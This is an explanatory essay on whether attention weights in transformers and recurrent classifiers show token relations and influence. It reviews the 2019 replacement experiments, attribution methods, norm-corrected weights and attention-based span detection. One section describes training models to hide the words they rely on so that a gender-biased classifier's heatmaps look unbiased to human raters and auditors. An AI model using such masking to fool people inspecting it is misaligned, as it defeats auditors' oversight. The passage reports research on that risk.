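# Attention weights as evidence of token relations, and their use in span detection

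## What an attention weight is and what it might be evidence of

An attention weight is a number that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, computes for a pair of tokens in a text. Tokens are the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks into which software splits the text before the model processes it. The weight sets how much of one token's content the network passes to the other. Because each weight belongs to a pair, researchers can print the weights for a sentence as a table. Some of these tables closely resemble a grammatical analysis, with large numbers for a pronoun and its noun or a verb and its object. Many researchers have therefore read attention weights as a record of which words a model relates to one another, though critics doubt that the weights support this reading at all. Others have used the weights to mark parts of a text, such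 as the insult in a comment or the invented fact in a summary.

People have read attention weights as relations between tokens since the transformer was introduced. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and suggested that attention might also make models easier to interpret. They reported that many parts of their network seemed to behave in ways related to the syntax and meaning of the sentences. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) still read the weights this way in *CodeTD*, a detector of faulty machine-written code, interpreting each weight as an "interaction force" between two tokens.

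### From tokens to weights

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward part, a small network, transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention part consists of several heads, which work in parallel and have their own learned parameters. The 2017 translation model represented each token with 512 numbers and processed the source sentence with six layers of eight heads each.

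A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine the weights; the value is the content that the weights scale. To find the weight that token i gives to token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key (it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results), then divides by the square root of d, the length of these vectors. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

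αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

The denominator sums over all the tokens i can attend to. In models that generate text from left to right, these are only i and the tokens before it.

As an example, we compute the row of weights for "herself" in the sentence "Anna hurt herself", treating each word as one token. We use invented numbers and set d = 4. Let the query of "herself" be (2, 0, 1, 0).

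| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 3, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| hurt | (1, 1, 0, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| herself | (−1, 0, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

This head's complete attention map would also have rows for "Anna" and "hurt". An obvious interpretation of the row for "herself" is that the head has linked the pronoun to the person it refers to.

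There are two reasons to be cautious about treating attention weights as evidence of token relations. First, the weights always sum to 1, so some tokens must receive weight even when none is useful to the head. Often this weight goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that such tokens receive a great deal of attention but contribute very little to the output. Second, a model with 28 layers of 16 heads produces 448 attention maps for every text, so anyone who looks for a map that shows a given relation has a good chance of finding one.

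### From weights to the output

The head uses its weights to form a weighted sum of the value vectors:

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

In the example, "herself" receives 0.67 times the value of "Anna", plus 0.24 times the value of "hurt", plus 0.09 times its own value. Another learned matrix converts this sum to the full width of the model, and the layer combines the results of all its heads. The weight therefore has a causal role, but because it is multiplied by the value vector, a large weight on a short vector adds little to the sum.

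The layer then adds the heads' result to the vector already at that position. The running sum across layers is called the residual stream. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) splits the vector that leaves the attention part into what came from other positions and what came from the position itself, and compares the lengths of the two pieces. By attention weights alone, other positions account for 97.1% on average in BERT-base, a widely studied language model. Taking value vectors into account lowers the figure to 85.2%. Including the residual connection lowers it to 22.3%, and including layer normalisation, a rescaling step, brings it to 18.8%. Most of the drop occurs because the old vector is still part of the sum and is large.

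Length is only a proxy for importance, and a later layer may depend on a short addition. In the deeper layers, the position's "own" vector also already contains what earlier layers brought in from its neighbours. Still, the measurement shows that the 97% is not the share of the result that comes from context.

The feed-forward part comes next and holds about two-thirds of a typical layer's parameters. It processes each position separately, but it can still change how much each token contributes to a position, because each vector it receives is already a mixture of several tokens and a nonlinear transformation can strengthen one ingredient and weaken another. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) estimated these contributions before and after this step and compared the two rankings of token pairs.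 On a scale where 0 means an unchanged ranking, the average change was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, an early text generator. The step tended to strengthen some recognisable combinations, such as the pieces of a single word, but the surrounding components partly cancelled its changes.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) argue in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* that attention weights do not directly determine a model's output, but reflect patterns of influence between tokens that can add to other methods of explanation. Whether this is right depends on what the weights are supposed to be evidence of.

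### Prediction, relation, influence

Suppose an attention head gives "herself" a weight of 0.67 on "Anna". A researcher might claim that such weights predict a label, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. She might also claim that the weight matches a relation a human would recognise, here between a pronoun and its antecedent, or that "Anna" influenced the model's later output through this weight. Each claim can be true while the other two are false, so each needs its own test.

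Testing the predictive claim requires labelled texts that were not used to build the predictor, and a comparison with simpler predictors. The comparison matters because the weights may predict the label only through a confounder, a third factor that affects both. Position in the text is an obvious candidate. If errors cluster late in an answer, and weights on the prompt shrink as the answer grows, the weights will predict errors even if the two are related only through position.

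Even accurate prediction from a model's internals is weak evidence of what the model knows. *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) calls treating it as strong evidence the prediction-as-explanation assumption, and tests the assumption on embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents words before the first layer. A predictor recovered human-listed properties of concepts from the embeddings with a score of 0.25 on one standard dataset. Replacing the correct category of each concept (a dog is an animal) with a random one lowered the score only to 0.23. Shuffling all the properties lowered it to 0.10, so the score did depend on some of the properties being correct, but the 0.25 is not evidence that the embeddings encode categories.

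To test the relational claim, the researcher needs human judgement. Annotators mark the antecedent of each pronoun, or the words that matter to a verdict, and she checks how often the weights match their annotations. This measures plausibility, the degree to which an explanation agrees with what a human would mark as relevant. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes agreement with human highlights as the common proxy for plausibility.

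The claim about influence concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight misreports what the model did.

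Testing faithfulness requires changing or removing part of the model or its input and measuring how the output changes. Two standard tests change the input. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence drops when the words that the explanation ranks highest are removed, and sufficiency measures whether those words alone preserve the prediction. Both tests are imperfect, because a sentence with words removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Still, they measure the words' effect on the model's output, which agreement with humans does not. When Sun compared several forms of highlighting, the form that linked pairs of phrases did best on most properties but showed a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotators.

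One can also intervene on attention itself, as Khan, P and Shaik (2026) did in *Deneb-Vritra*. They studied Laya, a model that chooses among answer options, each written as a name plus a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the misplaced name in 66.9% of 320 questions. They then blocked attention from the token where the model scores each option to that option's name, in layers 14 to 17 of 28. The rate fell to 16.2%, which is clear evidence that information travelled along those connections. Accuracy on questions with the original names barely changed (90.3% before, 90.0% after).

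Looking for large weights would have only partly identified where attention to the names mattered. Across layers, the amount of attention to the names rose and fell with the effect of blocking it (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match). Across individual heads the correlation was 0.01, so a researcher who picked the heads with the most attention to the names would have learned nothing about which heads mattered. However, no single head had a large effect, which makes the heads hard to rank by any method, and the study covers only one architecture and synthetic questions.

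Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, instead raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, hypothesizing that these tokens help a model hold on to context. Attention to them rose by 16 to 24%. Two small models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, did no better, a third showed preliminary signs of harm, and in a fourth the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what the model computes at their positions, and that the attention they receive is largely descriptive. I would draw a narrower conclusion about attention in general, because they applied the same boost to every head in every layer and confirmed the rise only for tokens five positions away, whereas the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The uniform increase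 did not help, but particular weights may still have influence, as the blocked connections in Laya did.

### Marking spans

Span detection means marking which consecutive tokens of a text have a given property, such as being abusive or hallucinated. Hallucinated content is generated content that the source, the image or the facts do not support. Suppose a source document contains only the sentence "The museum opened in 1931", and a model summarises it as "The museum opened in 1931 in central Oslo". An annotator marks the last three words as hallucinated. A detector gives every token a score and marks those above 0.5.

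| Token | The | museum | opened | in | 1931 | in | central | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator marks it | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Detector's score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Detector marks it | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

Precision is the share of marked tokens that should be marked, here 2 of 4, or 0.50. Recall is the share of tokens that should be marked which the detector did mark, 2 of 3, or 0.67. Token-level F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 / (0.50 + 0.67) = 0.57.

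All three depend on the threshold. If it is raised to 0.75, the detector marks only "central" and "Oslo", so precision rises to 1 and F1 to 0.80, even though the token scores haven't changed. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, and guessing would give 0.5. The example has 3 hallucinated and 5 sound tokens, which make 15 pairs. The hallucinated token scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUROC is 0.87. A detector can therefore have a good AUROC and still mark the wrong words at the chosen threshold.

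A span detector can use attention in two different ways. In one, the weights themselves mark the span. A developer trains a model to classify whole comments as abusive or harmless, runs it on a new comment, and marks the words that received the largest weights. This is attractive because the training data need labels only for whole comments, not for individual words. But it relies on the strong assumption that the words with large weights are the ones annotators would mark. If the marked words are also meant to explain the model's classification, they must be the words that influenced it.

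The other way is to treat the weights as inputs to a trained classifier. For each token in the summary, the developer might record the share of its attention that each head gives to the source document, then fit a classifier to tokens that annotators have labelled. This needs annotated spans, but it requires much weaker assumptions about what the weights mean. Low attention to the source may be evidence of hallucination in one head and evidence against it in another, and the fitting procedure will use both. If such a detector flags "in central Oslo", that supports the predictive claim, but it would have flagged the phrase just as well if the weights merely tracked each word's position in the summary.

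## The 2019 experiments that replaced attention weights

In 2019 several research groups changed the attention weights inside trained models and checked whether the predictions changed too. If a model classifies a film review as negative because it attends to the word "waste", then moving that weight to other words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) reported in *Attention is not Explanation* that it often did not, and their paper began the dispute over whether attention weights explain what a model does. Most of the models in these early experiments were recurrent networks with a single attention layer, not transformers.

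A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a vector, the hidden state, as it goes. The typical model in the dispute was a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions and joins the two hidden states at each word, so every hidden state can carry information from the whole text. An attention layer then gives the hidden state hₜ of each word a weight αₜ. The prediction depends on the weighted sum of the hidden states:

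ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Here θ is a vector of learned parameters, and σ turns the score into a probability.

A classifier of this kind gives each text a single row of weights instead of a full attention map, because no word attends to another. The query is usually one learned vector that serves for every text. The researchers therefore tested whether a large weight on a word shows that the word influenced the prediction, not whether a weight between two words shows that the model relates them.

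### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two measures of word importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance measures how much deleting the word changes the output. For each text, the paper ranked the words by attention weight and by each importance measure, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average τ for each dataset, with a range where classes or tasks differ. The last column is for a simpler model without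 recurrence, in which each hidden state depends only on its own word.

| Dataset | Task | BiLSTM: gradient | BiLSTM: leave-one-out | No recurrence: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | sentiment of film review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb | sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| ADR tweets | mentions of adverse drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
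| 20 Newsgroups | hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | world or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | diagnosis from hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | chronic or acute, from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN | questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI (three tasks) | questions about very short stories | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
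| SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means that the two rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs, where chance would give 50%. Jain and Wallace admit that how much agreement an explanation needs is subjective. They also admit that most words in a long text are irrelevant, and that the arbitrary order of these words may lower τ. They reply that this noise should equally lower the correlation between the gradient and leave-one-out importance, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation of either with attention. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle whether attention agrees with the other measures on the few words that matter most, which is what a reader of a heatmap wants to know.

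In the permutation test, they shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts with one dominant weight, the output hardly changed. In one negative film review, "waste" was the main reason for the verdict, judging by the original weights, and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of 0.006. Such a small change needs careful interpretation, because a very confident prediction has little room to move. A rise from 0.01 to 0.016, for example, would increase the odds of a positive verdict by more than half.

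In a more direct, adversarial test, Jain and Wallace searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones for each text but changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 in question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. The main exception was the diabetes task, where a few words in the notes clearly indicate the disease. When the model had predicted diabetes, changing the weights changed the prediction.

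These results led to what might be called the argument from alternative weights. If the weights explained the prediction, very different weights would give a different prediction. But very different weights often give the same one, so the weights do not explain it. The experiments support the second premise well for these models, so the dispute is mostly about the first.

### Two words with nearly the same hidden state

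Suppose a recurrent classifier reads "This movie was a waste of time" and divides its attention among three words. The hidden states of "waste" and "time" are almost identical, which could happen if the network carried the content of "waste" along to the end of the phrase. The numbers are invented. θ is (2, 1), and a probability near 0 means a negative review.

| Word | Hidden state | θ · h | Original weight | Swapped weight |
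|---|---|---|---|---|
| waste | (−2.0, 0.5) | −3.5 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| time | (−2.0, 0.6) | −3.4 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| movie | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With the original weights the score is 0.70 × (−3.5) + 0.10 × (−3.4) + 0.20 × 2.0 = −2.39, which gives a probability of 0.084. Swapping the weights of "waste" and "time" gives −2.33 and a probability of 0.089. In general, swapping the weights of words a and b changes the weighted sum by

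(αₐ − α_b)(h_b − hₐ)

This is zero when the two hidden states are equal, however much the weights differ. But swapping the weights of "waste" and "movie" instead raises the score to 0.36 and the probability to 0.59, so the model classifies the review as positive.

The swap refutes the explanation that the verdict was negative because the weight lay on "waste" and not on "time", but not the claim that the hidden state at "waste" pushed the model towards a negative verdict. That hidden state contributed −2.45 to a total of −2.39, even though another could have contributed nearly the same amount. Jain and Wallace write that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the verdict on their film review. But if the network had copied much the same content to both positions, either could have produced the verdict. Jain and Wallace concede that their search may sometimes find a second explanation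 that is just as good.

Whether a heatmap misleads its reader depends on why the hidden states are alike. Sometimes they are alike because the text repeats a word, as in a bAbI example that asks "Where is Sandra?" about a story in which John and Sandra both travel to the garden. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) notes that the alternative weights in the question-answering examples pick out another occurrence of the correct word. A reader would still learn that the answer came from "garden", though not from which sentence. In the invented review, by contrast, a heatmap that highlights "time" highlights the wrong word, because the network has moved the content of "waste" into the hidden state for "time". Swapping the weights cannot reveal this, but deleting "waste" from the text would.

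There is some evidence that similar hidden states are part of the problem in real recurrent networks. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states distinct, and the resulting models had more faithful attention weights, according to *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues.

### Setting the highest weights to zero

Attention could be used more modestly, to rank the hidden states by importance without any claim about the original words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this by setting weights to zero, rescaling the rest to sum to 1, and running the final classification again. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted ratings for reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. The main model had two attention layers, one over the words of each sentence and one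 over the sentences. Serrano and Smith changed only the weights on sentences.

Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random sentence. When it didn't, the two sentences usually had similar weights. In this respect, the weights did track importance. But in 84.2 to 89.6% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though these models typically assigned weights to ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over the text. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

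"Is Attention Interpretable?" reports an experiment that removed items one at a time until the model's predicted class changed, and compared different orders of removal. Removing items from highest to lowest attention weight often took fewer removals than a random order, but usually took more than ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to their attention weights. For every model with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before the attention layer), the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse.

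This comparison somewhat favours the gradient, because the gradient estimates how much each weight supports the chosen class, which is close to what the removal test measures. Attention weights cannot distinguish support from opposition. In the invented review, "movie" has twice the weight of "time", but removing "movie" would only make the verdict more negative. The comparison is still relevant, because anyone who reads a heatmap as a list of reasons for a decision mistakes a high weight for support.

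Serrano and Smith also varied the encoder. With a recurrent encoder and attention over single words, they often had to remove a large share of a text's words, usually out of hundreds, before the predicted class changed. With an encoder that combined each word only with its nearest neighbours, the class changed much sooner. Without an encoder it changed sooner still, and attention ranked words about as well as the gradient or better. The high correlations in the last column of the earlier table show the same pattern. In these models, attention weights were poor guides to a word's importance mainly when the encoder had spread each word's content across the text.

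### Retraining instead of replacing

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results but objected to the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. The adversarial search bypassed those parameters and set the weights separately for each text, so nobody had shown that any model would produce such weights. The search also had a lot of freedom. An average IMDb review in these experiments has 179 words, so the model reduces 179 weights to one number, and many sets of weights give the same number. Even in the three-word example, weights of 0, 0.81 and 0.19 give almost exactly the original score.

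In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and applied them to six of the binary classification tasks. The simplest was to train the same model with every attention weight fixed at the same value. If this model does as well as the original, the task does not need attention, and experiments on that task provide little evidence about whether attention can explain a model's predictions. The F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball newsgroup posts, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, so they dropped both tasks. Attention had agreed least with the other importance measures on the newsgroup posts, so the correlations that counted most against attention came from a task on which the model hardly needed to learn weights.

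Next, to see how much attention varies without an adversary, they trained eight models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters. The attention weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but for texts without diabetes the weights varied widely from seed to seed, so very different adversarial weights are less remarkable there.

The remaining two tests belong together. In one, which they call a diagnostic, they took the weights that a trained BiLSTM had assigned to each text, froze them, and gave them to a simple network that processes every word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. In the other, they trained a complete adversarial model to reproduce the original model's predictions with different attention. Its training minimised

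TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a marks the adversary and b the original model. TVD is the distance between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. They then tried the adversary's weights in the simple network as well. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
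|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

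The simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights helped far less than the BiLSTM's on three of the four tasks. The exception was Anemia, where the adversary's weights had also stayed closer to the BiLSTM's.

These results show that the trained weights carry information about which words are useful for the task, but not that those words influenced the BiLSTM. A BiLSTM can identify from the whole text which words fit its prediction, and weights that highlight those words would help a second network even if the BiLSTM had based its prediction on something else.

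For each of the four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversarial model whose attention weights differed from the original model's by an average divergence of at least 0.4, with F1 scores on a par with the original's. For most tasks, a larger difference in attention moved the predictions further from the original model's, and much further than the search on single texts had suggested. They concluded that Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easily one can manipulate attention. In their view, attention offers one of several explanations of a prediction that may be acceptable, and researchers should not expect it to give the one true explanation.

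I think the adversarial models show less about faithfulness than either side suggests. An adversary has its own parameters and may reach the same predictions in a different way, with weights that accurately describe its own computation. If it can make a prediction without using a word, that is not evidence that the original model did so too. The search on single texts keeps the model fixed but uses weights that the model would never compute. Setting a weight to zero is a more informative test of whether it mattered in a particular model, though this too produces weights that the model did not compute.

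### Models that hide the words they use

An adversary is better evidence when the experimenters know which words it must be using. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, built tasks in which certain words are indispensable and then trained models to put almost no attention on them. They added a penalty to the training objective,

−λ log(1 − Σₜ αₜmₜ)

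where mₜ is 1 for the words to hide and 0 for the others. The penalty is close to zero when the hidden words receive no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 1.

For one task, the researchers joined film reviews to randomly chosen opening sentences from Wikipedia and asked for the sentiment of the review. Without the review, a model can only guess. They trained several models, including the transformer BERT, with a penalty on attention to the review. BERT bases its prediction on the final vector of a special classification token, and the researchers restricted attention so that only this token could combine the review with the Wikipedia sentence. Before the penalty, the head that attended most to the review gave it 96.2% of the token's attention. With the penalty, that share fell to at most 0.01%, but accuracy only fell from 90.8% to 90.7%. BERT without the review scored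 50.4%, so the penalised model must have used words that appeared to receive almost no attention. Two simpler models lost much of their accuracy on this task, but on other tasks they stayed accurate with little attention on the relevant words.

Pruthi and colleagues traced how the simpler models did this. In a task that depended entirely on gendered pronouns, they set all remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the texts correctly, because it had already passed the information to neighbouring words. A model without recurrence could not do that, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Before the remaining attention was removed, it had relied on lengthening the pronouns' vectors, so that a tiny weight multiplied by a very long vector still affected the output.

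Three graduate students viewed heatmaps from models that distinguished physicians from surgeons partly by gender. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention, but none when they saw the manipulated attention, although the models' accuracy was about the same. They rated the trustworthiness of the manipulated heatmaps at 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 4, close to the 3.00 they gave the original ones.

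A company could therefore show an auditor a heatmap that makes a biased model look unbiased. The experiment shows that a word with negligible attention can still have more than negligible influence, so anyone who infers low influence from low attention needs to know how the developers trained the model. The experiment does not show that this mismatch occurs without training designed to produce it.

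### The case for attribution methods

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why anyone who wants to find out which words influenced a prediction should start from attention. They observe that the goal of most papers in the dispute is to tell a developer which input words mattered most, and that researchers already have methods for this. These attribution methods, which they call saliency methods, follow the whole computation from the input words to the output. An attention weight describes one point in between, where the vectors may already mix several words. And since critics test attention by comparing it with gradients, it would be simpler to use the gradients.

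The methods differ in what they measure. A plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed a little. Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates how much the input contributed. If the output is 3x and x is 0, the sensitivity is 3 but the contribution is 0. Other methods average gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, or delete words and measure the effect. None requires much code or computation. According to Bastings and Filippova, computing a gradient takes one line of code, and many of the methods need only one forward and one backward pass.

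Bastings and Filippova do not claim that attribution solves the problem. Some of the methods have produced unreliable results, and deleting words can leave unnatural text. A list of scores for single words is also an explanation only in a narrow sense. This last limit matters greatly for studying which tokens a model relates, because separate scores for "Anna" and "herself" do not show whether the model connected the two. Some attribution methods score pairs of words, but the standard ones don't. Bastings and Filippova accept that studying what attention does inside a model is worthwhile in itself. Their case against using attention to rank influential words seems convincing to me, but it mostly doesn't address whether attention shows relations between tokens.

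### What carries over to transformers

The survey by Bibal and colleagues lists 22 works with experiments, 9 of which include a transformer. One of its main findings is that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the task. Vashishth and colleagues found that when a model classifies a single text, attention acts as a gate that only scales its inputs, and changing the weights has little effect. Changing the learned weights clearly harms performance in translation, in comparing two sentences, and in networks built on self-attention, where tokens attend to other tokens of the same text. The insensitivity that Jain and Wallace found in their classifiers therefore does not necessarily extend to other tasks and models.

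But a model can depend on attention without depending on its particular weights. In a recurrent translation model, Pruthi and colleagues found that equal weights lowered the translation score from 24.4 to 18.5. When they trained the model to give less attention to the source words that corresponded to the word it was producing, attention to those words fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, but the score fell only to 23.7.

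The correlation test is also weaker evidence for transformers than it might seem. Bibal and colleagues describe a study in which Neely and colleagues compared several explanation methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. The methods agreed only slightly, even when attention was not one of the methods being compared. If the usual attribution methods disagree with each other, a low correlation between attention and one of them does not show which is wrong.

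Other parts of the dispute do apply to transformers. In their later layers, too, a weight may fall on a vector that no longer mainly represents its own word. Brunner and colleagues showed mathematically that part of a transformer's attention may have no effect on the output, so different weights can produce the same output.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out how attention differs from two kinds of attribution in a small transformer. Their model has one layer with several heads and classifies a text from the vector of a classification token. They derived a formula for the gradient and an approximation for LIME, which replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. In both formulas, a word's score depends on the product of its attention weight and its value vector, after the final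 layer has converted that product into a contribution to the classification. LIME in effect subtracts what the placeholder would have contributed in the same position.

An attention weight alone leaves out most of what determines a word's LIME score. If the final layer maps a word's value vector to zero, the word's attention weight contributes nothing to the score, however large it is. And since a weight is never negative, it cannot show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues give the example of a sentiment model given the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". Averaging the attention over heads, or taking the largest value, makes "popular" the most important word. LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input instead mark "questionable" as important and negative.

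They conclude that attribution methods yield more useful insights than attention alone. I see little room to disagree for this model, because the formulas show what the weights omit. However, their model has no residual connections or feed-forward part, and they caution that the results may not hold for deeper networks. The attention weight is also a factor in the formulas for the attribution scores, so the formulas don't justify treating it as irrelevant.

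More recent work on larger transformers mostly no longer asks whether attention as a whole is an explanation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers must then confirm by removing components and observing the effect. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which examines why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to, illustrates how little the maps may show. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, its mention in the instruction received on average 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These figures are averaged over all heads and layers, so they could conceal a few heads that behaved differently.

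Interventions can reveal more. Khan, P and Shaik blocked some of the attention in Laya, a transformer, which is roughly what Serrano and Smith had done by setting weights to zero. The effect was far larger than in most of the 2019 classifiers, probably partly because the blocked connections ran between particular tokens across several layers.

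## Weights corrected for the vectors they carry

A token with a large attention weight contributes little if its value vector is short, but a heatmap of weights doesn't show this. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it scales. This correction greatly changes which tokens appear to matter inside a head, but it still can't show whether a token counted for or against the model's prediction.

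### From weights to contributions

A head multiplies its weighted sum of value vectors by an output matrix, W_O. The head would get the same result by multiplying each value vector by the matrix first and adding them up afterwards:

yᵢ = (Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ) W_O = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (vⱼ W_O) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j as it enters the layer, and f(xⱼ) = (xⱼW_V + b_V)W_O is what the head makes of it, where W_V and b_V are the learned parameters that produce the value vector. No step is an approximation. The head's output is exactly a sum with one term for each token, and Kobayashi and colleagues measure each term by its norm, which is its length:

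‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Suppose a head at the word "barked" gives a weight of 0.7 to the full stop and 0.3 to "dog", and their transformed vectors have norms of 0.1 and 2 respectively. The full stop contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and "dog" contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. In a heatmap of the weights, the head would appear to attend mostly to punctuation, although "dog" contributes more than eight times as much.

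The uncorrected weight is the sensitivity of the head's output to f(xⱼ). Kobayashi and colleagues point out that it therefore has the same weakness as a plain gradient, since neither accounts for the size of what it multiplies.

In BERT-base, the vector norms within a head typically differ from their average by about 22%. In the most variable head, they range from 0.96 to 12.66. This variation is systematic. If it were random, the weights would still be a fair guide to the contributions on average.

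### Special tokens and frequent words in BERT

Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT's attention heads give large weights to the separator, a special token that marks the end of each passage. They suggested that a head attends to the separator as a way of having no effect when the text contains nothing relevant to the head's function. Changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions, which fits the suggestion. But the weights alone can't confirm it, because they don't show how much the separator's vector contributes to the head's output.

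Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and recorded the weights and norms in all 144 heads. The separator, the classification token and punctuation had large weights but generally small contributions. The table gives the rank correlation between a token's weight and the norm of its transformed vector.

| Tokens | Correlation of weight and norm |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
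| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

For the separator, large weights tend to fall on short vectors, so the weight and the vector's length largely cancel. This is good evidence that the heads putting large weights on the separator are doing nothing.

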